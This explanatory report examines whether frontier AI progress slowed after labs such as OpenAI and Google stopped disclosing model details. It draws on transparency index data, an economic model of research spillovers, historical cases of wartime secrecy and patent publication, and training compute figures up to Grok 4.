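# Did frontier AI progress slow after labs stopped publishing how their models are built?

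## What labs stopped publishing, and when

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast body of writing to predict the next piece of text, and can then answer questions, write code or translate. A frontier model is one that was among the most capable when it was released. A few organisations, usually called labs, build these models. They include OpenAI, Google (with its research arm Google DeepMind), Anthropic, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

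For some years these labs described their frontier models in detail. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., May 2020) described the size, data and training settings of GPT-3 closely enough for a rival with the money to attempt something similar. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) had about a hundred pages of test results and safety findings but almost none of that information. Most leading labs moved the same way. This shift gives a rough test of the common belief that AI progress depends on shared research. The field developed through shared papers, including the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. If the belief is right, progress should have slowed once labs shared less.

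People care about the answer partly because they disagree over whom secrecy harms. A lab's engineers can still use the methods it withholds, and they lose only what other labs withhold. Outside researchers who look for flaws and design safeguards may lose more, since they cannot see what data a model was trained on or how it was trained. Defenders of secrecy reply that published methods help rivals and malicious users build dangerous systems sooner. That argument partly depends on secrecy slowing someone down. If frontier progress did not slow, secrecy may have hindered safety research more than capability research, the work of making models more powerful.

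### Compute, efficiency, benchmarks and reasoning models

During training, a lab adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions fit the training text. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes.

Brown and colleagues showed how to calculate training compute from a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. Processing each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to six per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The calculation leaves out the attention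 operation, which typically takes less than a tenth of the total. Anyone with the two inputs can repeat the calculation, so a lab that wants to conceal its compute has to conceal at least one of them. For undisclosed models, outsiders have to estimate compute from indirect evidence.

A model's quality depends on algorithmic efficiency as well as training compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and it rises with better network designs, cleaner data and better training settings. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A lab that triples its training compute and doubles its algorithmic efficiency gets a model that would have taken six times the original compute with the old methods. Secrecy mainly affects efficiency, because a lab can buy more chips whatever its rivals publish,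 but it used to learn many of its better methods from their papers.

Researchers compare finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the best known is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. OpenAI measured 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for the earlier GPT-3.5. A score means less if the questions were in the training data, and outsiders can hardly check that when a lab keeps its data secret.

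A reasoning model is trained, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers instead of imitating text), to work through a problem at length before answering. Some current products let the user set how much effort the model spends on this, which *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) treats as the defining feature. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, eighteen months after the GPT-4 report, so labs were already publishing less when this major change in training took place.

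### GPT-3 and GPT-4 side by side

The table sets the two OpenAI documents against each other.

| Item | GPT-3, Brown and colleagues | GPT-4, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion parameters, with seven smaller versions from 125 million to 13 billion | No figure |
| Architecture | Transformer with 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide; room for 2,048 tokens of input | "Transformer-style"; accepts images as well as text |
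| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, with the calculation | No figure |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | No description |
| Data | Five named sources, with the size and share of each | Public data and data under licence from other companies |
| Training method | Optimiser, learning rates, batch sizes and regularisation, with their values | Next-token prediction, then reinforcement learning from human feedback |

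The GPT-3 paper is most detailed about its training data. About 60% of the training mix came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 22% from a collection of pages gathered by following links, 8% from each of two collections of books and 3% from English Wikipedia. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) The researchers started with 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text. They trained a simple classifier to recognise documents resembling those in better collections, kept mostly the documents it scored highly, and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes. The paper also discloses that a filter meant to remove benchmark questions from the training text failed on long documents such as books. OpenAI could not afford to train the model again, so the researchers published a table of the overlap for each benchmark and dropped several tests.

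In 2020, OpenAI published most of the method behind GPT-3. But Brown and colleagues described the two book collections in its training data only as "internet-based books corpora", without listing their contents. OpenAI also kept the trained parameters private and sold access to the model over the internet.

The GPT-4 report's main technical claim is that OpenAI could forecast the result of a very large training run from small ones. The team fitted a curve of the form L = aCᵇ + c to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here L is the loss (the model's error in predicting text), C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small models, with c being the loss that would remain however much compute was used. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. But OpenAI scaled the compute axis of the accompanying graph so that GPT-4 sits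 at 1. Readers can see that the method works and how the runs compare in size, but they can't work out how much compute any of them used.

OpenAI was similarly selective about data. It said that it had added part of the training set of GSM-8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, to GPT-4's training data, and had accidentally included portions of another benchmark, BIG-bench. It did not say what else the data contained.

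### The reasons OpenAI gave

In the report, OpenAI briefly cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for withholding information. It said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent interviewed Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, for The Verge a day after GPT-4's launch. Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build, and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding details, though he expected that to change as models became able to do more harm. He considered the training data, like the parameter count, to be technology worth guarding.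 Some observers had suggested that OpenAI also kept the data secret for fear of copyright claims. When Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material, Sutskever did not reply.

Asked why the company had changed its approach, he answered: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing AI makes no sense if it is going to become extremely powerful. This argument applies to releasing models for anyone to run, and less well to withholding a parameter count. In a talk clip from the following month, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he conceded that open models prevent power from being concentrated among the people who build them, and that current capability was "not that high", but said that opening powerful future models would be irresponsible. By his own account, then, the safety case for secrecy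 in 2023 was mostly about models that did not exist yet, and competition was the main reason at the time.

The idea of publishing less was older than GPT-4. In an email from OpenAI's first months, which the company made public in March 2024 and Willison (2024) reproduced, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime because it helped with recruitment.

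Critics objected at once, mostly on safety grounds. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI told Vincent that people cannot judge where a model will fail unless they know what went into it, and gave the example of a self-driving car that had never been trained in snow. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, accepted OpenAI's right to keep its secrets but asked how outside researchers were supposed to propose fixes. Sutskever agreed there was "merit" in the idea that wider study of models helps to develop safeguards, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that purpose. Such access lets researchers test what a model does, but does not explain where the behaviour came from.

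Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later sounded less sure of the policy. In January 2025, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek surprised the industry with a strong model that anyone could download, he told Reddit users that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about openness and that he favoured publishing more research, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). That August, OpenAI released two open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), but it did not release the parameters of GPT-5, its flagship model launched the same month.

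### Google, Anthropic and the labs that kept publishing

Google went from publishing detailed accounts of its models to withholding much of that detail within about a year. Its April 2022 paper on the PaLM model was roughly as detailed as the GPT-3 paper, giving the parameter count (540 billion), the amount of training text (780 billion tokens), a breakdown of the data and a description of the chips. Its May 2023 technical report on PaLM 2 omitted the parameter count and most of the architecture, though Google disclosed that the largest PaLM 2 model was considerably smaller than the largest PaLM and took more compute to train. The December 2023 report on the first Gemini models gave parameter counts only for the two smallest versions, which run on phones.

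The restrictions later reached ordinary research papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made publication harder and was imposing a six-month delay on generative AI papers it considered strategic. This is milder than never disclosing a parameter count, because the method is eventually published, but it restricts research ideas and not only the details of one product.

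Unlike labs that stopped publishing these details, Anthropic has no earlier, open flagship model to compare with its later ones. Former OpenAI staff, including Brown and Mann, who are listed first on the GPT-3 paper, founded it in 2021. It published papers on its experimental models and on training methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques its own answers against written principles. But it launched its commercial model, Claude, in March 2023 without publishing a parameter count or a compute figure.

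Other developers kept publishing. Meta's July 2024 paper on Llama 3 gave the largest version's parameter count (405 billion) and training compute (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and described the training at length, although it was vague about where the text came from. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team also published detailed technical papers. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released its OLMo models with their data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that a public consortium in Switzerland has done the same with a national model.

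Full releases of this kind are rare, though. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Outsiders can therefore know as little about how an open-weight model was made as they do about a closed one, and the recipe may be more useful than the parameters to a rival trying to build a better model.

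### What the Transparency Index measures

The only systematic record of company disclosure over these years is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compiled since 2023. They check each company's flagship model against 100 indicators, each worth a point, on what went into the model, what the model is, and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third and latest edition, and Exame was still reporting its results as current in October 2026 (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*).

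| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Highest score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The team collected public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same indicators; companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | New and stricter indicators; only some companies submitted reports |

The averages rise and then fall, but both changes are hard to interpret. Much of the 2024 rise came from the change in procedure, because companies' submissions included previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For 2025, the team rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to meet, and four companies new to the index, all with low scores, entered the average. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

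Comparing each company with its own earlier score removes the effect of newcomers, but not of the new indicators. Between 2024 and 2025, the French lab Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, by Stanford HAI's figures. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and took the last two places in 2025.

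The strongest evidence that labs began publishing less comes from companies that disclosed a fact one year and withheld it the next, because a change in criteria cannot explain that. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of them in 2025, even though its total score rose from 25 to 66 over the three editions.

A total score on the Index is a poor guide to whether a lab shares its methods. In 2023, months after its much-criticized report, OpenAI scored 48 with GPT-4, well above the average, while Google scored 40 and Anthropic 36 (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI could earn points for usage policies and risk evaluations. DeepSeek, whose papers engineers elsewhere studied closely, scored 32 in 2025. IBM, which does not compete at the frontier, scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history.

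Wan and colleagues found that companies were most opaque about training data, training compute and what happens after a model's release. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero in the category for basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results. OpenAI had published a table of this overlap for GPT-3 five years earlier. The Index began after the GPT-4 report, so it cannot document the change from 2020 to 2023, but it shows that withholding these details had continued and become normal among the largest labs.

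### Dating the disclosure break

March 2023 is a convenient date for when labs stopped publishing, but others are defensible. OpenAI was already documenting its models less by then. GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the first version of ChatGPT in late 2022, had no single technical document, so Afridi and colleagues had to piece together an account from research on human feedback, product announcements and model pages. Google was still publishing how its models were built in the spring of 2022 but had stopped by the spring of 2023. The reported delays at Google DeepMind became public two years later, and Meta's fall in the Index came later still.

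The GPT-4 report remains the best single marker of when labs stopped publishing how their models are built. It accompanied a frontier model, OpenAI stated in writing that it was withholding these details and why, and Google followed two months later. But two features of the change affect any comparison of the years before and after it.

GPT-4 belongs to the open period, because its builders had read the detailed papers that Google, DeepMind and others published up to 2022, as had the teams then working on its competitors. If secrecy slowed progress, the effect would appear in later models, once the published research had begun to go out of date.

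Most labs stopped publishing architecture and data details first and research papers later, while some developers never stopped publishing. Such a gradual change is unlikely to have caused a sharp drop in any measure of progress in 2023. Any slowdown would more probably be spread over several years, which would make it harder to separate from other causes.

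## How withheld methods could slow progress, and by how much

Economists use the word spillover for the benefit that one organisation's research gives to others. Google published its Transformer design, for example, so every lab could use it without repeating the work. When labs withhold such findings, each has less to build on. The term "secrecy tax" here means the progress lost each year because labs withhold findings, compared with what the same effort would have achieved if they had published. Nobody can measure it directly, because there is no second AI industry in which the labs kept publishing. An estimate has to come from reasoning about how secrecy affects research, and from historical cases in which governments or wars abruptly changed how much researchers could learn from one another.

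### What labs lose when rivals stop publishing

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. If a lab finds a better way to filter web text and publishes it, every other lab can train a better model by reading about the method and implementing it. If the lab keeps the method to itself, only its own models improve until someone else discovers or copies it.

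Bostrom described a field in which researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. He noted that ideas also spread when staff and interns changed employers. When a lab stops publishing, fewer of its ideas reach its rivals, but some still do because employees leave to join them.

Secrecy also makes labs repeat each other's work. Suppose five labs with equal research budgets each spend a tenth of their budget on the same question, such as how to mix text from different sources. Together they spend half of one lab's budget, when one lab could have found the answer for a tenth and shared it. Some repetition is useful, because separate teams may find different answers or expose a mistake. But a lab that doesn't know what its rivals have tried can't choose which work is worth repeating.

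Mistakes may also last longer when methods are withheld. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) draws on computer security, where most experts now reject the idea that hiding how a system works is enough to protect it. Security researchers invite outsiders to look for flaws, and they usually publish a flaw once the developer has had time to fix it, so that other designers can avoid the same error. Brown and colleagues did something similar for AI when they reported that their own filter for test questions had failed. Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly.

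Weaker checking probably slows frontier progress only a little, because a lab that reads a mistaken claim about training can test it by training a small model. Safety researchers outside the labs usually can't run such a test.

Secrecy could also make it harder for labs to hire. Bostrom argued that researchers like to work where they can publish, partly because publications build their reputation with future employers. He thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers. Sutskever also gave recruitment as a reason for openness in his early email. But secrecy mainly hurts a lab's hiring when the lab is unusually secretive. Once most leading labs withhold their methods, researchers who want to work on frontier models have few open employers to choose from.

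### What secrecy might add

The main argument that withholding methods could speed progress comes from an economic tradition that goes back to Joseph Schumpeter's 1942 work. A firm that has to share every idea earns little from any of them, because its rivals can offer the same thing without having paid for the research. A temporary monopoly keeps prices high, but its profits also give the firm a reason to invest in the next idea. Investors might likewise spend less on an AI model if they expected competitors to reproduce it from the accompanying paper. A lab that withholds its methods might therefore attract more money, hire more researchers and make more discoveries than if it published them.

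Bostrom accepted this argument but listed several reasons why firms would still do research if they had to share it. Doing original research keeps a firm's staff able to understand and use research done elsewhere. Copying takes time, so the originator has a head start even when it hides nothing. Some firms also own something that the new idea makes more valuable. His example is a mining company that invents a way to reach its own difficult ore deposits and profits even if other miners copy the technique. A technology company with data centres to fill or products to improve could benefit in a similar way.

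Bostrom also distinguished a rule or norm that makes every developer more open from one developer's own decision to publish more. When only one developer publishes more, the other firms keep their usual reasons to invest, and he thought the extra openness would plausibly speed progress, especially if it concerned theory or process innovations (better ways of making a product). He cited an exception, a 2003 model of economic growth by Gilles Saint-Paul in which, for some parameter values, research given away by a philanthropist displaces so much commercial research that growth falls. For a change that affects every developer, Bostrom concluded that economic theory could not determine whether openness helps or hinders progress.

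The events of 2023 resemble both cases. OpenAI made its own decision, but most leading labs soon did the same, so the general case fits the following years better. The withheld information is mostly about process, including how labs select data and set up training, and Bostrom thought openness was most helpful for this kind of knowledge. Still, he did not expect marginal increases in openness to have "more than a modest influence on the speed of AI development". However, he was considering small increases in a field that was already open, and the change after 2022 was a large decrease.

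Bostrom expected openness to have a larger effect on the gaps between competitors. If everyone has the same algorithms, labs differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them can work near the frontier. If every lab has to make all the necessary discoveries itself, a lab's chance of winning rises more than in proportion to its size. Secrecy should therefore widen the gaps between labs, even if it hardly slows the leader.

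He thought close competition was dangerous because a leader with rivals just behind it cannot pause to make a system safe without giving up its lead. He also expected safety research to be fairly open in any case, so general openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research and leave less time to prepare. On this view, secrecy about capabilities could help safety, but only if safety researchers can do their work without the withheld details. Critics of the GPT-4 report thought they could not.

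### Why the leader has most reason to withhold

Mathematical models of research races help explain which findings labs keep back. In the simplest kind, several groups pursue one discovery and the first to make it takes all the credit. Suppose lab A is three times as likely as lab B to make the discovery in any month, which gives A a 75% chance of winning. If sharing partial results doubles each lab's monthly chance, A still has a 75% chance of winning but both labs can expect the discovery sooner, so both do better by sharing everything than by sharing nothing.

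The result changes if sharing helps one lab more than the other. Suppose sharing raises A's monthly chance by half but triples B's. A's advantage shrinks from 3:1 to 3:2, and its chance of winning drops to 60%. A now has a reason to keep its results secret, and once it does, B has little reason to share its own. This roughly fits the competitive reasons OpenAI gave for withholding GPT-4's details.

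Another kind of model treats research as a project with several stages. A group that publishes can claim credit for every stage it has finished that nobody else has published. If the early stages earn plenty of credit relative to their difficulty, researchers do best to publish as soon as they can. This describes academic science fairly well. Commercial AI development is different because most of the money comes at the end, when there is a product to sell.

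In both kinds of model, a lab has the most reason to hide the findings that would help its competitors most. Counting published papers can therefore underestimate the loss from secrecy, because a lab could keep publishing hundreds of papers a year and still withhold most of what its competitors want to know.

### A model with five labs

A simple model gives a sense of the possible size of the secrecy tax. Take n equal labs, each doing one unit of research. A lab can use all of its own findings and a share φ of the findings of the other n − 1 labs, counted by usefulness and including whatever arrives through departing staff or copied products. It therefore draws on research effort E, where

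E = 1 + φ(n − 1).

Algorithmic efficiency then grows at a rate proportional to E raised to the power λ. Doubling E doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. A value below 1 makes sense because findings overlap and because a lab's chips limit how many ideas it can test. The model leaves out the possibility that ideas become harder to find over time.

As an illustration, suppose there are five labs, each contributing one unit of effort, and the exponent λ is 0.5. If secrecy cuts the share of rivals' findings that reaches each lab from 0.9 to 0.5, the effort each lab draws on falls from 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 units to 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 units. The rate of algorithmic progress falls to (3 ÷ 4.6)^0.5 ≈ 0.81 of its old level, a slowdown of about 19%.

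The effect on the models themselves is smaller, because labs also increase their training compute. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training compute grows fivefold. Effective compute, their product, grows 15-fold. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln 3 + ln 5 = 1.10 + 1.61 = 2.71, and efficiency supplies about 41% of it. If efficiency's contribution shrinks by 19%, the sum falls to 2.50, a slowdown of about 8%, and effective compute grows about 12-fold a year.

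The result depends heavily on φ and λ. In the table, φ starts at 0.9 in every case. Each cell gives the slowdown in algorithmic efficiency, then in effective compute.

| Share of rivals' findings after the change | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5%, 2% | 9%, 4% | 17%, 7% |
| 0.5 | 10%, 4% | 19%, 8% | 35%, 14% |
| 0.1 | 26%, 10% | 45%, 18% | 70%, 28% |

The number of labs matters less. The main example has five labs. With the same φ and λ, algorithmic progress slows by 11% if there are two labs and by 22% if there are ten. The size of a lab makes a similar difference. Progress slows by 11% at a lab that does as much research as its four competitors combined, and by 24% at one that does a quarter as much as each of them. This agrees with Bostrom's argument that closed development favours large groups.

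In the same model, all five labs would have to raise their research by 53% to cancel the loss, which would bring the research effort each lab can draw on from 3 units back to 4.6. A single lab acting alone would need 2.6 times its original effort, because its rivals' unchanged research still reaches it only in part. For secrecy to make up for the loss in this example, the profits it protects must fund a 53% increase in research that would not otherwise have taken place. Money that would have gone into AI anyway can hide the loss but doesn't reduce it.

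Neither φ nor λ is known for AI labs, but economists have measured what happened in three earlier cases when knowledge stopped flowing or began to flow sooner.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

A patent normally gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how the invention works. In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the patent office to order that an invention be kept secret and to withhold the patent. By the end of the war, the office had issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering roughly one application in 25. They applied to subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office cancelled nearly all of the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

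Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that date to measure the effects of secrecy. Officials had picked out the important inventions to keep secret, and secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. Because this ruled out a simple comparison between secret inventions and others, he compared inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time. An application from 1940 could have been secret for five years, and one from 1945 for a few months. For each filing year, he measured the gap between secret patents and other patents of the same class, and examined how it changed over the war. As a check, he did the same for patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left public, and found no such change.

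Among inventors without government wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference came from citations by other organisations and not from inventors citing themselves, as one would expect if secrecy had kept the ideas from outsiders. It appeared in citations from patents filed three to four years after the original and then faded, which Gross read as a missing generation of follow-on inventions.

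Firms with a high share of secret patents during the war were less likely to continue patenting in the same fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government contracts accounted for most of it. Gross could not be certain whether the affected firms had stopped inventing or only stopped patenting.

The most useful result for AI may be that secrecy had no measurable effect on citations to government contractors' patents. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, so some of their knowledge still reached the people most likely to use it. AI researchers who change jobs carry knowledge between labs in a similar way, without needing permission. In the model, φ may have stayed fairly high for the contractors and fallen a long way for everyone else.

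Unlike commercial secrecy, the wartime orders could keep an invention off the market as well as out of print. Gross found that almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogues. OpenAI sells access to the models whose methods it withholds, so it can earn money from its secrets and competitors can study what the models do. The wartime changes in what firms worked on are therefore a poor guide to AI. The effect on follow-on inventions is a better guide, but Gross measured it only by whether later patents cited an invention, and the citation record begins in 1947.

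### Earlier publication of American patents

The second case, by contrast, is a move to earlier disclosure. Until the end of 2000, the US patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, on average about three and a half years after filing. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required publication 18 months after filing for applications made from 29 November 2000 onwards. Inventors who did not seek patents abroad could opt out.

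To isolate the effect of the law, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003 with "twin" applications for the same inventions in Europe, where the patent office had always published after 18 months. General shifts in the economy or in the quality of inventions would affect both twins, so a change in the American twin alone would point to the law. The working paper put the average gain in speed at about two years, and the journal version (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) put it at about one and a half.

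After the change, US patents received 14.7% more citations over ten years than expected from their European twins. They also received their first, third, fifth and seventh citations 25–29% sooner. Citations by the patent's own owner did not rise significantly. The European office was already publishing the same inventions, so the comparison measures only the added effect of US publication. CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation*, a summary by the same three economists, describes the result as a lower bound.

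Duplication also appeared to fall. Very similar patents overlapped less than before, and inventors abandoned fewer applications. More distantly related patents overlapped more, probably because inventors were drawing on newly visible work from neighbouring fields.

The law also gave some evidence on Schumpeter's argument. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the US Senate that early publication would harm inventors and stifle the flow of new inventions. Hegde and colleagues compared firms by how much the law had sped up publication in their fields. Firms in fields where publication sped up by about 16 months more (one standard deviation) raised their research spending by 4%. In the model's example, labs would have to raise their research by 53% to make up for secrecy, but under this law, less secrecy led firms to do slightly more research.

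But an inventor who publishes a patent keeps a legal monopoly over the invention, and the act also let patent holders claim royalties for use of an invention between publication and grant. An AI lab that publishes a training method often has no comparable protection. For example, it would be hard to prove that a rival had privately used a particular data filter. The 4% result is evidence that disclosure doesn't always discourage investment, but it can't show what would happen if labs had to publish unpatented methods.

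The findings on speed apply more readily to frontier AI. Citations increased most in fields where many applicants had opted out of early publication, a sign that they valued secrecy, as frontier AI labs do. But patents are only one of many ways engineers learn, and a delay of 18 months to two years is very different from never publishing. The six-month embargo that Google DeepMind reportedly placed on some papers in 2025 is closer to what Hegde and colleagues studied than the GPT-4 report is.

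### Scientists cut off after 1914

The most severe case is the collapse of international science in the First World War. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies how the war split scientists into an Allied camp, including Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott, which officially ended in 1926, that kept their former enemies out of most international conferences.

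Iaria and colleagues used library stamps to measure the interruption. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. The delay grew to about 500 days in 1917 and was still about 100 days between 1921 and 1923. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. The share of scientists' citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Hostility would have reduced citations to older enemy research too, but scientists kept citing enemy work from before the war, so the most likely explanation is that they did not know about the new work.

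Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists whose fields had depended on enemy research with scientists in the same camp whose fields had not. In American biochemistry, where Germany led the world, 32% of pre-war citations to frontier research had gone to the other camp, compared with 6% in American biology. After 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than expected from the biologists' record. Scientists who had relied heavily on foreign frontier work also produced less research that earned a Nobel Prize nomination. The results held after controls for war deaths, field, and countries where fighting took place, and they hardly changed when chemists, who did most of the weapons work, were excluded.

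Output fell about twice as much for scientists who lost access to the top 1% of research, measured by later citations, as for those who lost access to the top 3%. It fell 5 to 15 times as much, in absolute terms, for above-average scientists as for the rest. If AI labs withhold mainly their best findings, and if the readers who could have used them are the strongest researchers at other labs, the harm may be large even though most papers still appear.

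The case also gives a rough check on λ. If the average fall in citations applied to American biochemists, they lost touch with about a quarter of the frontier research they had been using (85% of 32% is 27%). With λ at 0.5, that loss would reduce their output by only about 15%, but it fell by a third. The comparison is loose, because paper counts are not the same as progress and the biochemists had other troubles in those years. Still, the 19% in the worked example could be too low for the same fall in φ.

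In other ways the comparison with the war overstates the effect of secrecy on AI. University scientists depended on journals, conferences and personal contact, and the war stopped them all at once. Engineers at American AI labs often live in the same cities, change employers and can use each other's products the day they launch. Many also still read detailed papers from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Scientists who relied on colleagues in friendly countries may be a better comparison. Their journals came late and their conferences were cancelled, but contact continued, and their output fell by a smaller amount that was not statistically significant.

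### What the data should show, and when

The worked example leads to a prediction for each kind of measurement. The table assumes that training compute grows at the same speed with or without secrecy, and that benchmark scores and the length of task models can complete keep pace with the logarithm of effective compute. The starting rates for the last two rows are round numbers chosen for easy comparison.

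| Measure | Open publication | After φ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Grows 5× a year | Grows 5× a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Grows 3× a year | Grows 2.4× a year |
| Time for the compute needed for a fixed result to halve | 7.6 months | 9.4 months |
| Effective compute | Grows 15× a year | Grows 12× a year |
| Combined benchmark score | Gains 10 points a year | Gains 9.2 points a year |
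| Length of task that a model can complete | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every 6.5 months |

The slowdown should be clearest in algorithmic efficiency, but calculating that requires knowing a model's training compute, which outsiders can often only estimate. Benchmark scores and task lengths are easier to observe, but the slowdown should change them only slightly. After three years at the slower rate, effective compute would be a little over half of what it would otherwise have been, but labs would reach each level of performance only about three months late. A postponed product launch could produce the same delay on a chart.

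Labs could also make up the loss by spending more on compute. If training compute grew 6.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, effective compute would still grow 15-fold a year and benchmarks would show no slowdown. Training compute is therefore the first series to check. If its growth sped up after 2023, steady benchmark scores would be only weak evidence that secrecy had no effect.

The timing is harder to predict. Any slowdown would be delayed while published research went out of date and while labs designed, trained and released new models, which takes many months. Suppose φ fell to 0.7 in 2024 and to 0.5 from 2025. Algorithmic progress would then slow by 9% in 2024 and by 19% from 2025, and the effect would reach benchmarks as labs released models built with the newer methods. The delay varied widely in the historical cases. Output fell soon after 1914 for the scientists who depended on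 enemy research, but the gap in Gross's patents appeared three to four years after filing. With a delay as long as Gross's, the effects of a change in March 2023 would be clearest in 2026 and 2027. AI methods go out of date faster than wartime engineering did, so a period of effects beginning in 2024 seems more plausible. Labs also began to release reasoning models in that period, and any gain from those could hide a loss from secrecy.

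Secrecy should affect the labs behind the frontier sooner and more strongly than the leaders, because they depend more on other people's findings. Catch-up progress should slow, meaning that the compute later developers need to match an earlier frontier model would fall more slowly. The best lab's lead over the next few should also lengthen. If followers kept catching up as quickly as before, the most likely explanation would be that φ had not fallen far, and the secrecy tax on the leaders would be small too.

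## Training compute before and after the change

Labs that learned less from their rivals after 2023 could have made up for it by training on more chips. The best record of whether they did is the largest public database of AI models, kept by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI. Epoch takes training compute figures from developers' papers where it can and estimates the rest.

### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

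The table lists the training compute of some of the largest language models since 2020. OpenAI published GPT-3's figure, and PaLM's follows from the parameter and token counts in Google's paper (6 × 540 billion × 780 billion). The other figures come from Epoch.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Developer's own calculation |
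| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Published parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Reported hardware and training time |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Published parameters and tokens |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Company statements, hardware and training time |
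| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Guess from Anthropic's earlier models |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Company statements, scaled up from Grok-3 |

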